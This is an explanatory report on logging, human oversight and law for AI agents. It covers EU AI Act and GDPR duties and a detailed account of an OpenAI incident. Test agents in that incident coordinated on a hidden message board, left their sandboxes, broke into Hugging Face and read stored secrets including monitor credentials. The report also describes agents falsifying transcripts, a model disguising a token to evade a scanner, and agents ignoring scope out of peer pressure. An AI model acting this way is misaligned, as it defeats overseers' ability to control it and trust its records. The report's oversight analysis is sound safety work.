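Suppose Priya, a sales manager, has an agent that handles her email. Her company is bidding for a contract with a customer, Hartwell, and a confidential file gives the lowest price her company would accept. Priya wants her colleague Alex Moreno to check the file, but the agent sends it to Alex Morgan, a buyer at Hartwell.

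| Time | Entry in the log |
|---|---|
| 10:02:11 | Priya types "Send Alex the pricing file for the Hartwell bid" |
| 10:02:14 | The agent searches her contacts for "Alex" and gets both people, with their employers |
| 10:02:20 | The agent requests to email Morgan, and the harness asks Priya, "Send pricing.xlsx to Alex M.?" |
| 10:02:23 | Priya approves |
| 10:02:24 | The mail service accepts the message |
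| 10:02:25 | A monitor raises an alert about a confidential attachment going outside the company |
| 11:40:00 | Tom, in the IT department, opens the alert |

The log also contains the versions of the model and harness and the company's system instructions, which forbid the agent from sending prices to outsiders. An access record shows that Tom connected the agent to the mail service in March and set no limit on recipients.

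These records let an investigator establish most of what matters. Priya's request was ambiguous, but the contact search gave the agent enough information to notice the ambiguity, and its instructions ruled out Morgan. Priya approved in three seconds, but the approval prompt would have looked the same for either Alex. Nothing in the mail settings stopped the message, and the alert then waited more than an hour and a half. The company has good reason to rewrite the prompt and restrict the recipients, but less reason to discipline Priya.

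The reason the model picked Morgan is harder to establish. The model might have written in its reasoning that Morgan works at Hartwell, which would be a plausible explanation. But Ezell and colleagues caution that such reasoning doesn't always match the process that produced the action.

Clock errors can also make events appear out of order. If the mail service's clock ran five seconds slow, its entry would read 10:02:19, and the email would seem to have gone out before the harness prompted Priya.

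### The same email with records missing

Without the approval record, the investigator knows that the email went out but not whether anyone approved it. Priya may have approved it, or she may have turned on auto-approve weeks earlier. The harness may also have failed to hold the message when it should have, and retraining Priya wouldn't fix that. An entry that read only "approved" would be little better, because it wouldn't show that the prompt left out Morgan's surname.

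Without the system instructions that were in force during an incident, nobody can tell whether the agent broke a rule or followed one. The company might have told it to send bid documents to the customer's contact, in which case the mistake began with the company. The current instructions may not settle this, since an administrator may have edited them after the incident. Ezell and colleagues cite the chatbot Grok, which in May 2025 brought up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. Its developer, xAI, traced this to a change in the system prompt. Without a record of that change, an investigator could easily have blamed the model's training.

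The access record shows how the agent was able to send the file. Without it, the investigator can't tell whether Tom authorised email to outsiders, Priya lent the agent her password, or the agent used a credential it had found. The access record also shows which other files the agent could have sent, so the company can tell how much else was at risk. The tool calls show only the file it did send. If the agent was using Priya's account, the mail service's records would name her as the sender. An identifier of the kind Chan and colleagues propose, or a separate account for the agent, would avoid that confusion.

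### Keeping records out of the agent's reach

These conclusions all depend on the entries being true. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which covers the Hugging Face break-in, found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the roughly 1,300 transcripts, recording actions or results that didn't match what had happened. Every case METR found was a small and obvious test, and the agents' reasoning was about fooling an automated scorer, not people. But METR couldn't rule out more careful falsification, which would be harder to spot.

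An agent shouldn't be able to write to its own log. Keeping Claude Code's log on the user's machine is convenient, but an agent with unrestricted access to that machine might be able to change it. It is safer for software outside the agent's environment to write each entry to a separate store, using an account the agent can't access. The store can refuse edits and deletions until the entries expire. It can also add to each entry a digital fingerprint calculated partly from the previous entry's fingerprint, so that changing an old entry creates a detectable mismatch.

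Fingerprints don't help when an entry was false from the start. To detect a false entry, the deployer needs a second record from a system the agent doesn't control. The mail service's log would show that the file went to Morgan even if the agent's log listed Moreno.

Comparing the transcripts with a second record also reveals gaps. METR drew 100 random messages from the agents' message board and looked in the transcripts for the actions that had posted them. It estimated that the transcripts covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. A deployer could run a similar check every month by taking 100 of the agent's sent emails from the mail server and looking for the matching tool calls.

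Logging can also fail without anyone tampering with it. ISO/IEC's 2025 draft would require developers to document how a system responds to such failures, for example when the log's memory is overloaded. An agent that can make payments or delete data should postpone those actions until logging works again.

### What complete records cost

Storage is often the smallest cost. If each run produces four megabytes of text, or about 700,000 words, a company with 1,000 runs a day would accumulate about 1.5 terabytes in a year. At two cents per gigabyte a month, storing that much would cost roughly $30 a month. Screenshots take up much more space, as does saving the whole conversation again with every tool call. The harness can avoid that repetition by saving each piece once and noting which pieces the model received.

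Reading the logs is far more expensive. The transcripts METR examined often ran to many millions of tokens, the word fragments that a model processes. At 250 words a minute, a person would need about 150 hours to read a three-million-token transcript. Even with AI agents doing most of the reading, METR used about $400,000 worth of computing credits, which OpenAI provided free. That comes to about $300 per transcript, although the total also covers the analysis of more than 70,000 messages and files. Recording the time of each action would have cost very little, but the transcripts lacked these times, so METR had to estimate them and check its method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved.

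Chan and colleagues list ways to record less, such as keeping summaries, a sample, or only the significant actions. A sample helps estimate how often an agent makes mistakes, but a company that keeps one run in 100 will probably have no record of Priya's email. A log of significant actions would include the email but leave out the contact search, a harmless lookup that turns out to be important evidence.

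A better compromise is to record everything and delete most of it later. Ezell and colleagues recommend keeping complete logs for an initial period, which should be longer if the agent handles something risky, such as purchases, and extended if an investigation begins. They cite Anthropic's 2025 default of 30 days. That can be too short, since Anthropic took 72 days to discover the false police tip. Where harm is irreversible, CEN's draft requires logs to last until someone can identify the harm, and some laws set their own minimum periods. Some business customers arrange for the developer to store nothing by default, so they need to keep their own logs.

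A complete log of what Priya's agent does also records most of her working day. Chan and colleagues warn that as agents take over more of what people do, information about agents will reveal more about their users, and that governments or deployers could abuse it for surveillance. Redaction helps if it preserves the distinctions needed to reconstruct what happened. If software replaces both Alexes with "[name]", the log no longer shows the mistake. Labels such as "colleague 1" and "customer 1" keep it visible, and a separate list with more restricted access can link the labels to people.

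Chan and colleagues would also limit how much detail each reader sees and how many records they can open. Priya's manager might see only that the agent sent 40 emails outside the company this week. An investigator with a good reason could open the email to Morgan.

Developers have their own secrets to protect, including system instructions and models' raw reasoning. OpenAI let METR's team read unredacted transcripts, mostly while working on its premises, but limited the published report to quoting 30 excerpts of reasoning verbatim. The team could therefore examine the evidence directly, but the public has to trust the team's selection. Ezell and colleagues acknowledge that confidential investigations can leave companies unaccountable to the public, and suggest releasing part of the data or reporting regularly on trends.

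### Someone has to read the log

*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) notes that collecting incident information doesn't by itself reduce risk. Priya's company had an accurate record of the alert within a second of the email, but Hartwell still learned the company's lowest price.

Reading logs can prevent the next mistake, partly because a reader may notice behaviour that no monitor checks for, and the deployer can then add a rule for it. Someone who reads 20 randomly chosen runs every working day will come across a mistake about once a week on average if it affects one run in 100, but only about once every two years if it affects one run in 10,000. A deployer worried about rare but serious mistakes therefore needs a monitor that checks every run, however good the log is.

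## What laws and official guidance require

Legal requirements for an AI agent depend mostly on its job, and much less on how autonomous it is. Detailed European rules on oversight, logs and incident reports will soon apply to agents that rank job applicants. An agent that rewrites a company's billing software may be able to do more damage, but few AI-specific rules apply to it. Official guidance covers both kinds of agent, though nearly all of it is voluntary.

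### When an agent is high-risk under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its main oversight duties apply to "high-risk" systems. The Act has no separate category for agents, but the European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* explains that its definitions of AI systems and general-purpose models are broad enough to include them, so the ordinary rules apply. The Commission describes its thinking on agents as "only preliminary".

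Under the Act, a provider develops a system, or has someone develop it, and supplies it or puts it into service under its own name. This is roughly what earlier sections call the developer. A deployer uses a system under its own authority. The definition of a deployer given in the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) excludes personal, non-professional use, so someone who connects an agent to a private mailbox has no deployer's duties.

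An agent can be high-risk if it is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, and the product needs a third-party safety assessment (Annex I). It can also be high-risk if its use is listed in Annex III, such as deciding who gets credit or a job. The European Commission's *AI Act* gives CV-sorting software as an example. Annex III doesn't list writing code.

Agents sold for any kind of office work are harder to classify. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), classification depends on how the provider presents the product in its manuals, contracts and advertising. If those materials describe a broadly useful agent and don't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the agent counts as high-risk, particularly where such uses are feasible and foreseeable. A provider whose advertisements show the agent ranking CVs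 can't avoid this classification by excluding that use in its terms of service. Read literally, the guidelines could cover many general-purpose agents now on sale. But they aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* reports that the Commission plans to adopt a final version by the end of the year.

A deployer can also make an ordinary agent high-risk by changing its intended purpose. If a provider has properly excluded recruitment from the agent's uses, but a company's HR department uses it to rank applicants, the company may take on the provider's duties as well as its own.

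A hiring agent usually remains high-risk even if a person approves its results. Angene's *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI* (2026) explains that a tool may be high-risk if it materially influences an employment decision, even when a human makes the final one. The Act has four exceptions for systems with a listed use, including exceptions for narrow procedural tasks and preparatory work, but McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight* says they are of limited help to employers.

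The high-risk duties don't apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending regulation of 8 July, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The start date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for Annex I products. A company that follows an official harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the matching part of the Act. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing its research service keeps up to date, only the standard on quality management had come out by October 2026, and the one on logging and human oversight was still in development.

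### Logs, overseers and incident reports

The Commission publishes the Act article by article, and five articles contain most of what matters for overseeing an agent.

| Article | Who must act | Main duty for a high-risk system |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | Build it to record events automatically throughout its life |
| 14 | Provider | Design it so that people can oversee it effectively |
| 19 | Provider | Keep the logs it controls for at least six months |
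| 26 | Deployer | Assign capable overseers, monitor use, keep the logs it controls for at least six months |
| 73 | Provider | Report serious incidents, normally within 15 days |

Under the European Commission's *Article 12*, the system must be able to record events that help identify risks and substantial modifications, and that help the provider and deployer monitor it. The article lists what a log must contain only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, so a provider of a hiring agent has to decide for itself whether to record each tool call or the wording of each approval prompt. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that recording inputs, outputs and tool calls is not enough where people and AI work together, because many failures come from unclear delegation or poor oversight. Article 12 can be read as requiring more than that,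 but its wording doesn't compel that reading. A company that wants to be able to reconstruct an incident should still record how work was delegated and overseen.

The six-month minimum appears in Article 19, as reproduced by the law firm activeMind.legal, and in Article 26. Six months would have been long enough to investigate the false police tip. The period must also suit the system's purpose. In some countries a rejected applicant can bring a discrimination claim years later, which is a reason to keep hiring logs longer. But data protection law forbids keeping personal data longer than necessary.

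The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out more concrete duties for deployers. The people who oversee the system need competence, training, authority and support. An employer must tell workers and their representatives before it uses a high-risk system at work, and a deployer whose Annex III system helps make decisions about people must inform those people. If the deployer has reason to think that using the system as instructed presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and tell the provider and the authorities. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by the privacy professionals' association IAPP, warns that an organisational chart doesn't prove that oversight exists. IAPP would expect a named reviewer, a statement of what that person may decide, a trigger for intervening, an escalation route and a record of what happened.

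A "serious incident" is one that leads, directly or indirectly, to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights. A hiring agent that screens out women could therefore cause a serious incident without any technical fault. The deployer must tell the provider immediately. The European Commission's *Article 73* then requires the provider to report as soon as it establishes a likely link between the system and the harm. The provider has at most 15 days, or ten for a death and two for a widespread infringement or a disruption of critical infrastructure. The first report may be incomplete. Until it has informed the authorities, the provider may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later investigation of the causes, so replacing the model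 before then could be unlawful.

The time limits for reporting an incident start when the company becomes aware of it, so a company with poor monitoring can discover a harm months late and still report it on time. According to Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, the duty to report incidents starts on the same dates as the other high-risk duties.

### What "effectively overseen" asks for

The European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design a high-risk system so that "natural persons" can effectively oversee it while it is in use. A software monitor can help those people but can't replace them, and reading the log a month later isn't enough by itself. The article sets no catch rate or other measure of effectiveness, but it requires oversight to aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. A reviewer who misses nearly every mistake doesn't serve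 that purpose, even if they log many approvals.

Oversight must be in proportion to the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. The provider can build the measures into the system or specify measures for the deployer to carry out. Either way, the overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output, override or reverse that output, and halt the system "in a safe state". For an agent, a safe halt has to stop both the model and any programs it has started, such as a script sending rejection emails.

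Article 14 names only one psychological weakness, automation bias, and requires providers to enable overseers "to remain aware" of it. This requirement is modest because knowing about a bias doesn't remove it, and the effect of a warning in a training course may fade as quickly as the effect of seeing a failure seemed to in the programming experiment. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) similarly argues that the provision was written with over-reliance in mind but cannot prevent it. Planting known mistakes in the queue would measure over-reliance, but Article 14 doesn't explicitly require this.

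Remote biometric identification is the only use that requires a second reviewer, so an AI agent used for hiring doesn't need one. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. EU or national law can waive this for policing, migration, border control and asylum where it considers the requirement disproportionate.

Article 14 also does not require a person to approve each action. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* interprets it as requiring that a human be able to override the system, not that one be present. That interpretation seems right for output that has no effect until someone uses it, such as a ranked list. But an agent's output may be an action that has already taken effect, such as sending an email, which nobody can then override. For actions that are both serious and irreversible, the power to override is therefore of little use unless the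 harness holds the action before it is carried out. A provider could reasonably conclude that Article 14 requires approval for those actions but not for harmless searches.

### Whether Article 14 suits agents

Some researchers think agents can meet Article 14 if developers design them for it. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) proposes properties for an agent's architecture and matches them to the article's list. Inspectability corresponds to monitoring the system and noticing anomalies, and what the paper calls articulability helps people interpret its output. The match shows that a compliant design is conceivable, but not that people using it would catch an agent's mistakes.

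*Regulating AI Agents* (2026) is more doubtful, arguing that the article assumes a kind of control that is hard to establish over agents in practice. The evidence in earlier sections supports this for fast agents. Nobody had time to interrupt the PocketOS deletion, whereas a recruiter has time to decide whether to disregard a ranked list. The argument is weaker where the harness can hold an action, because the hold gives the overseer time to intervene.

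*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) argues that a company that has people review everything an agent does complies with "the letter of Article 14" but defeats the article's purpose. The point about purpose is persuasive, but it is doubtful that such a company complies with the letter, because the article's text includes the word "effectively". It would be hard to describe a hiring agent as effectively overseen if its reviewers missed as much as Anthropic's testers did late in a session.

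*AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) concludes that high-risk agents cannot currently comply with the Act if their behaviour drifts in ways the provider can't trace. A provider assesses whether a high-risk system complies before selling it, and certain unplanned changes afterwards count as a "substantial modification". An agent that adapts through memory and feedback may change its behaviour a little every day, and a provider that can't trace those changes can't tell whether it is still offering the system it assessed. Keeping a fixed model version and a record of what the agent has stored in memory would make compliance more plausible. The paper also warns that reinforcement learning could lead an agent to evade oversight, which listing the overseer's powers would not prevent.

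### Decisions that software makes alone

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, already gives people the right not to be subject to a decision made solely by automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Refusing someone a job interview can have such an effect. The right does not apply where the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the result.

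Under the European data protection authorities' 2018 guidelines on automated decisions, a company can't avoid the article just by having an employee click to approve each decision. The review must be more than a token gesture. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. A recruiter who sees only the agent's score, or who confirms 400 rejections at nine seconds each, hasn't considered the relevant data.

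In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal examined how Uber had deactivated drivers whom its software flagged for fraud. Uber said that staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found that their role was little more than symbolic. Later that year, the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender who receives it relies on it heavily. By the same reasoning, an agent's ranking of job applicants could be an automated decision even if a recruiter sends the rejections.

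The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 defines a solely automated decision as one with no "meaningful human involvement". A high approval rate is a weak guide to whether a reviewer's involvement was meaningful, as it is for coding agents. Better evidence would be how long the reviewer spent, what they could see, and whether they stopped deliberately planted mistakes.

### Voluntary guidance written for agents

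Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in January 2026. The framework advises organisations to limit an agent's access and autonomy before deployment, make named people accountable, test and monitor the agent, and tell users what it can do. It also advises them to check for over-reliance on the agent. Its advice on human approval, including the triggers described earlier, is much more specific than anything in Article 14, but the framework is not legally binding.

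In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) started an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026. It supports industry standards, open protocols that let agents work together, and research on agents' security and identity. A related NIST project covers how organisations can identify agents and control what those agents are authorised to do. This would help with the problem in Priya's case, that an agent using a person's account leaves records in that person's name. NIST's standards are voluntary unless a contract or a law makes them compulsory.

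In May 2026, the national cyber security agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US issued joint guidance called *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. It recommends starting with low-risk tasks, giving an agent no more access than it needs, and requiring human approval for high-impact actions. PocketOS's setup didn't follow the advice on access, because its agent could reach a token that controlled the whole hosting account. The guidance isn't binding, but it may matter after an accident, because a court can consider official recommendations when deciding whether a company took reasonable care.

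### The United States in December 2026

The United States has no federal statute on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. The main national measure is a set of voluntary commitments, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. An auditor could check whether a company's off-switch works, but the accord gives people harmed by an agent no right to compensation.

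*The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), from the news site Transformer, compares three major proposals before Congress. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. The FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, while the MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. That could help outsiders such as the car-rental firms in the PocketOS case, though this depends largely on how the final text defines an unintended action. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start.

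State law already requires some incident reports. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since 1 January 2026, requires developers of the largest models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. New York's RAISE Act will set a 72-hour limit when it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

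California's definition is narrow. It covers loss of control of a model that causes death or injury, and harm from a "catastrophic risk", which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Such an incident could be a cyberattack that a model carries out with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". A developer must also report a model that deceives it to get around its controls, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, but only if the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. The OpenAI model that disguised a token to get past a scanner did something similar, but probably did not show a materially greater catastrophic risk. The PocketOS deletion and the false police tip fall well short of the catastrophic-risk threshold.

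### A hiring agent and a coding agent

Suppose a company in the EU uses one agent to screen job applicants and another to write and deploy its software.

| | Hiring agent | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk under the AI Act | Yes | Normally no |
| Human oversight | Now: meaningful involvement, unless a GDPR exception applies. From 2 December 2027: Articles 14 and 26 | No rule specific to AI |
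| Logs | From 2 December 2027: automatic, kept at least six months | No rule specific to AI |
| Incident reports | Now: personal data breaches. From 2 December 2027: serious incidents too | Now: personal data breaches, and exploited flaws in products the company sells |
| Staff training | Now: measures to support AI literacy | The same |

Suppose 1,000 people apply for a job, and the hiring agent rejects 800 and passes 200 to a recruiter. Nobody has reviewed the 800 rejections, so they are solely automated, however carefully the recruiter reads the other 200 applications. Having a person spend two minutes on each rejection would take about 27 hours. The company could instead rely on a GDPR exception, but consent is weak when the applicant needs the job. The 2018 guidelines accept that automated shortlisting may be necessary when an exceptional number of people apply, but their example involves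 tens of thousands of applications. With 1,000, the company would do better to pay someone to review the rejections.

When the high-risk duties start, the company will also have to tell applicants about the agent, give the recruiter real authority to overrule it and keep its logs. The provider will have to supply a way to override and stop the agent. An agent already on the market by the cut-off date will be exempt from the Act unless its design later changes significantly. Providers replace models so often that few should rely on this exemption.

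In the US, federal discrimination law applies whether a person or an agent ranks the candidates, but it doesn't require human review of each decision. Since October 2025, California has required employers to keep data from automated hiring decisions for four years, compared with the AI Act's minimum of six months. New York City requires an annual bias audit of many automated hiring tools.

Far fewer duties apply to the coding agent. The AI Act's transparency rules can apply if it deals directly with people or generates content. According to Nannini and colleagues, the Cyber Resilience Act also applies if the agent's code goes into products with digital elements, such as apps or connected devices. Since 11 September 2026, makers of such products have had to give an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in one, whether a person or an agent wrote the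 faulty code. The agent could also fall into the high-risk class if the company used the agent's records to evaluate the programmers who work with it, because monitoring workers' performance is an Annex III use.

If a coding agent deleted a customer database, as at PocketOS, Article 73 of the AI Act wouldn't require a report even after 2027. The GDPR probably would, because it counts the accidental loss of personal data as a breach. The company responsible for the data has 72 hours to notify the data protection authority, unless the loss is unlikely to put anyone's rights at risk. The GDPR also requires appropriate security for personal data. That rule is the most likely to stop a company from giving a coding agent access to a live customer database with its permission prompts turned off, which Article 14 of the AI Act wouldn't prevent.

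## How a system comes to run unmonitored

An agent can run unmonitored even if the company keeps all the logs the law requires and pays for several monitors. "Unmonitored" can describe at least five conditions, and a remedy for one may not fix the others.

| Condition | What it means | Example from earlier sections | What would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| No record | Nothing stores what the agent did | Agents exchange messages on a channel the harness doesn't log | Network records and logs the agent can't reach |
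| Unread record | The record exists, but nobody reads it | Anthropic took 72 days to find the false police tip | Software that reads every run |
| Monitoring gap | Monitors exist but don't cover this work | Auto mode doesn't review edits inside the project folder | A list of everything that is running, compared with what the monitors read |
| Mishandled alert | An alert goes off, but people misjudge it or leave it | The alert about Priya's email waited more than an hour and a half | A rule that pauses the agent until someone clears the alert |
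| Stranded warning | Someone sees the problem but can't stop the agent, or doesn't tell those who can | Summer Yue watched her inbox empty from her phone | Authority to stop a run, and a known person to tell |

Fixing one condition often exposes the next. A company that adds monitors without deciding who answers them will mostly get more unanswered alerts.

A deployer can test for several of these conditions fairly easily. If the model provider's usage records show 10,000 runs this month and the monitor read 8,000, then 2,000 runs went unmonitored. The deployer can test the response to an alert by triggering a harmless one on a Saturday night, timing how long the agent keeps running, and finding out on Monday who heard about it.

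### Eight weeks of warnings at OpenAI

Agents in OpenAI's training runs were supposed to work separately, but in May 2026 they began leaving one another messages on an internal service that supplied software packages. Agents taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit flaws in software, later used the service the same way, and in July some of them broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI's technical report shows that the company had three warnings before the break-in.

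| Date | What someone noticed | What followed | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled the July alert didn't know about the board | Stranded warning |
| 27 June | A security tool flagged a scan of the research network | Responders found the message board but let the run continue | Mishandled alert |
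| 5 July | An alert led responders to an unauthorised administrator account | OpenAI rebuilt the service and restarted the tests on 7 July | Mishandled alert, stranded warning |
| 11 to 13 July | Hugging Face detected an intruder | OpenAI's monitors didn't raise an alarm | Monitoring gap, unread record |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion | OpenAI asked whether its own data was affected | Unread record |
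| 19 July | A security tool flagged unusual use of credentials | OpenAI began stopping the tests five and a half hours later | None, but the response was slow |

OpenAI doesn't say whom the team told about the board in May. The team may have told people who saw it as an oddity of one training run, or may have told nobody outside the group. Either way, the people who needed the information six weeks later didn't have it.

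The responders on 27 June got the diagnosis largely right. They traced the scan to ExploitGym and recognised that agents were using the package service to post messages to each other and to reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff then advised that nobody needed to stop the run, plausibly because agents in ExploitGym are meant to hack, so an alert about hacking could look like the test working as planned. But the agents weren't meant to talk to each other or leave their sandboxes. Anyone who tests dangerous abilities should write down beforehand what would be out of bounds, because responders can't rely on bad behaviour looking unusual.

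The alert on 5 July came after the agents' traffic had crashed the package service. OpenAI closed the hole it had found, removed the exposed credentials, rebuilt the service and told the software's maker about the flaw. These steps suited a software fault but did much less about the agents, which had been looking for faults and could look for others. The June responders had identified the message board eight days earlier, but the leaders handling the new alert didn't know it existed. The tests resumed on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet by 00:06 UTC on 8 July.

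The first data left a Hugging Face server at 04:38 UTC on 11 July. Hugging Face counted about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, or one every 12 seconds, according to The Decoder. OpenAI was storing transcripts in which the agents discussed the attack, but no person or monitor was reading them. Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July. In its first public statement about the incident, OpenAI (2026) credited Hugging Face with detecting and stopping the activity on its own systems.

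When Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, neither company had connected it to OpenAI's tests. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer, to ask whether the intruder had affected its data. OpenAI's own transcripts contained the evidence of who the intruder was, but according to The Decoder, Hugging Face had already gone to the FBI by the time OpenAI worked it out.

OpenAI's alert went off at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, eight days after the first data left Hugging Face. It concerned a different attack, in which agents were breaking further into OpenAI's research systems. After investigating, responders began stopping the tests at 17:37. In the meantime, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool, and gained administrator access to a cluster of machines. On 20 July, responders found that the agents' files contained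 credentials Hugging Face had revoked after the break-in, which linked the two investigations.

Even then, OpenAI didn't know everything that was running. By 23 July, staff had reported shutting down all work that used the family of research models behind most of the attack. On 29 July, OpenAI found another version from the same family still in use and shut it down too.

When they made the June decision, the responders couldn't know what would happen two weeks later, but they could have known that pausing risked much less than continuing. A pause on 27 June would have delayed a test. By late August, OpenAI had locked away the research model, and its largest planned training run was on hold. OpenAI now says it should have responded earlier to some of the early signals.

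### Why nobody was reading the agents' reasoning

In July, OpenAI's chain-of-thought monitors already covered most of its staff's use of coding agents and many of its most advanced training runs, but not these evaluations. According to the technical report, the monitoring effort had concentrated on internal coding rather than research work. The risk was probably highest in the unmonitored evaluations, since they combined a new and very persistent model, a task that called for hacking, and fewer safeguards than OpenAI's products have.

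OpenAI reduced the safeguards because it wanted to measure the most a model could do, and a filter that blocks hacking would have hidden that. But this is a reason to switch off only the monitors that block actions or interrupt the agent. OpenAI could still have run a monitor that reads the reasoning and pages a person throughout the test, because it would not have changed the score unless that person stepped in.

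For models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI now requires chain-of-thought monitoring during all reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards) and all evaluations that use tools. For models in its more powerful Astra class, it requires this monitoring for every other use with tools as well. The company is also building a system that automatically ends an evaluation if the people it pages don't respond.

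The capability threshold is a weak point because a weak model with internet access may need more monitoring than a strong one without it. The Anthropic model that sent the false police tip was a small one, and an older Claude model broke into a company this year with basic techniques (described below). OpenAI's stated goal of monitoring every workload in which a model is connected to tools is better than its current rule because it would base monitoring on what the agent can reach.

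### Would the current monitors have caught it?

OpenAI claims that its current monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. If the breach is dated from when data first left Hugging Face, that means before 04:38 UTC on 10 July. The monitors would have had plenty to detect by then, because the agents had been on the internet for two days, rebuilt their message board and taken over a customer's application at the cloud company Modal.

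The monitors would also have had many chances to catch the agents. METR counted 53 agents posting within three hours of the first message on the main board, about two days before the breach. If a poor monitor had only a 10% chance of flagging each agent, and its misses were independent, the chance of it missing all 53 would be 0.9⁵³, or about 0.4%. In practice the misses would be related, because a monitor that misses one agent is likely to miss others with similar reasoning. But the agents often wrote openly that their actions were out of scope, which should have made them fairly easy to catch. The claim that the monitors would have raised an alarm is therefore believable.

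It is harder to judge how well they would have done without hindsight, because OpenAI improved its monitoring after studying the incident. OpenAI doesn't say whether the deployed monitor includes those improvements.

OpenAI also gives no false-alarm rate with the claim. METR reports that these experiments launched at least tens of thousands of agents. If 20,000 agents were running and the monitor wrongly flagged one in 100, responders would get 200 false alarms from a single set of tests. They might start dismissing them, especially in a hacking test, where much of the agents' reasoning sounds alarming. METR didn't check OpenAI's claim, because the company's safeguards were outside the scope of its investigation.

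OpenAI could settle much of this with two tests. It could run the 7 July version of the monitor on the following week's transcripts, and run the current monitor on an incident that played no part in its design. In both tests, it should report how many harmless runs the monitor flagged.

Even a correct page might not have prevented the breach. OpenAI had already received three warnings, and on 27 June responders looked at an alert, understood most of it and let the run continue. Under OpenAI's new rule, responders to a severe alert must pause the activity unless they can quickly show that the alert is false. This rule may matter more than the better monitor. The June responders had established that their alert was real, so the rule would have required them to pause the run if OpenAI had counted the alert among the most severe.

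### None of about 1,200 agents told a person

The agents themselves could have alerted a human. METR estimates that about 1,200 of them used the message board and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. It searched the transcripts and found no agent that tried to alert a human, though between three and six considered it. METR used AI models for the search, so it may have missed a case.

One of those few agents noticed exposed credentials and reasoned that reporting them wasn't its task. Another recognised evidence of a serious breach and wrote, "We can notify? No user." No user was in fact waiting for an answer, and METR found no sign that agents looked for another way to report.

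Some agents took their concerns to the message board instead, and sought permission from each other for some risky actions. One agent saw a private key in a log and called on the others to contain the problem urgently. Another asked for consent to email the owner of a private dataset and request access. A third agent refused because it considered the email social engineering, which means manipulating a person to get access, and the agent that had asked complied.

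This is a problem for any design in which the agent decides when to involve a person. Feng and colleagues' Level 4 depends on the agent recognising consequential actions, which they doubted it would do reliably. Here many agents recognised that the attack was out of scope and continued anyway. One reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

If the 1,200 agents had acted independently, the rule of three used earlier would put the chance that an agent like these reports a problem below one in 400, since none of them did. But they influenced one another, so that limit is less certain. Almost all of them also came from one research model that OpenAI had trained for persistence. Other models may do better, and an agent with a user present is in a different position. Anthropic's finding that Claude often stops to ask questions comes largely from sessions in which someone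 could answer.

A deployer shouldn't count an agent's willingness to ask as oversight in an unattended run. It would still be easy to give the agent a tool that stops the task and messages a named person, and to tell it that using the tool doesn't count as failure. Such a tool might have helped in the test, where agents had no good way to hand back an impossible task. None of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. OpenAI is now training its models to stop safely or ask for clarification when a task is broken. But nobody has shown that agents like these would use a reporting tool under pressure, so the harness should hold dangerous actions whether or not the agent asks.

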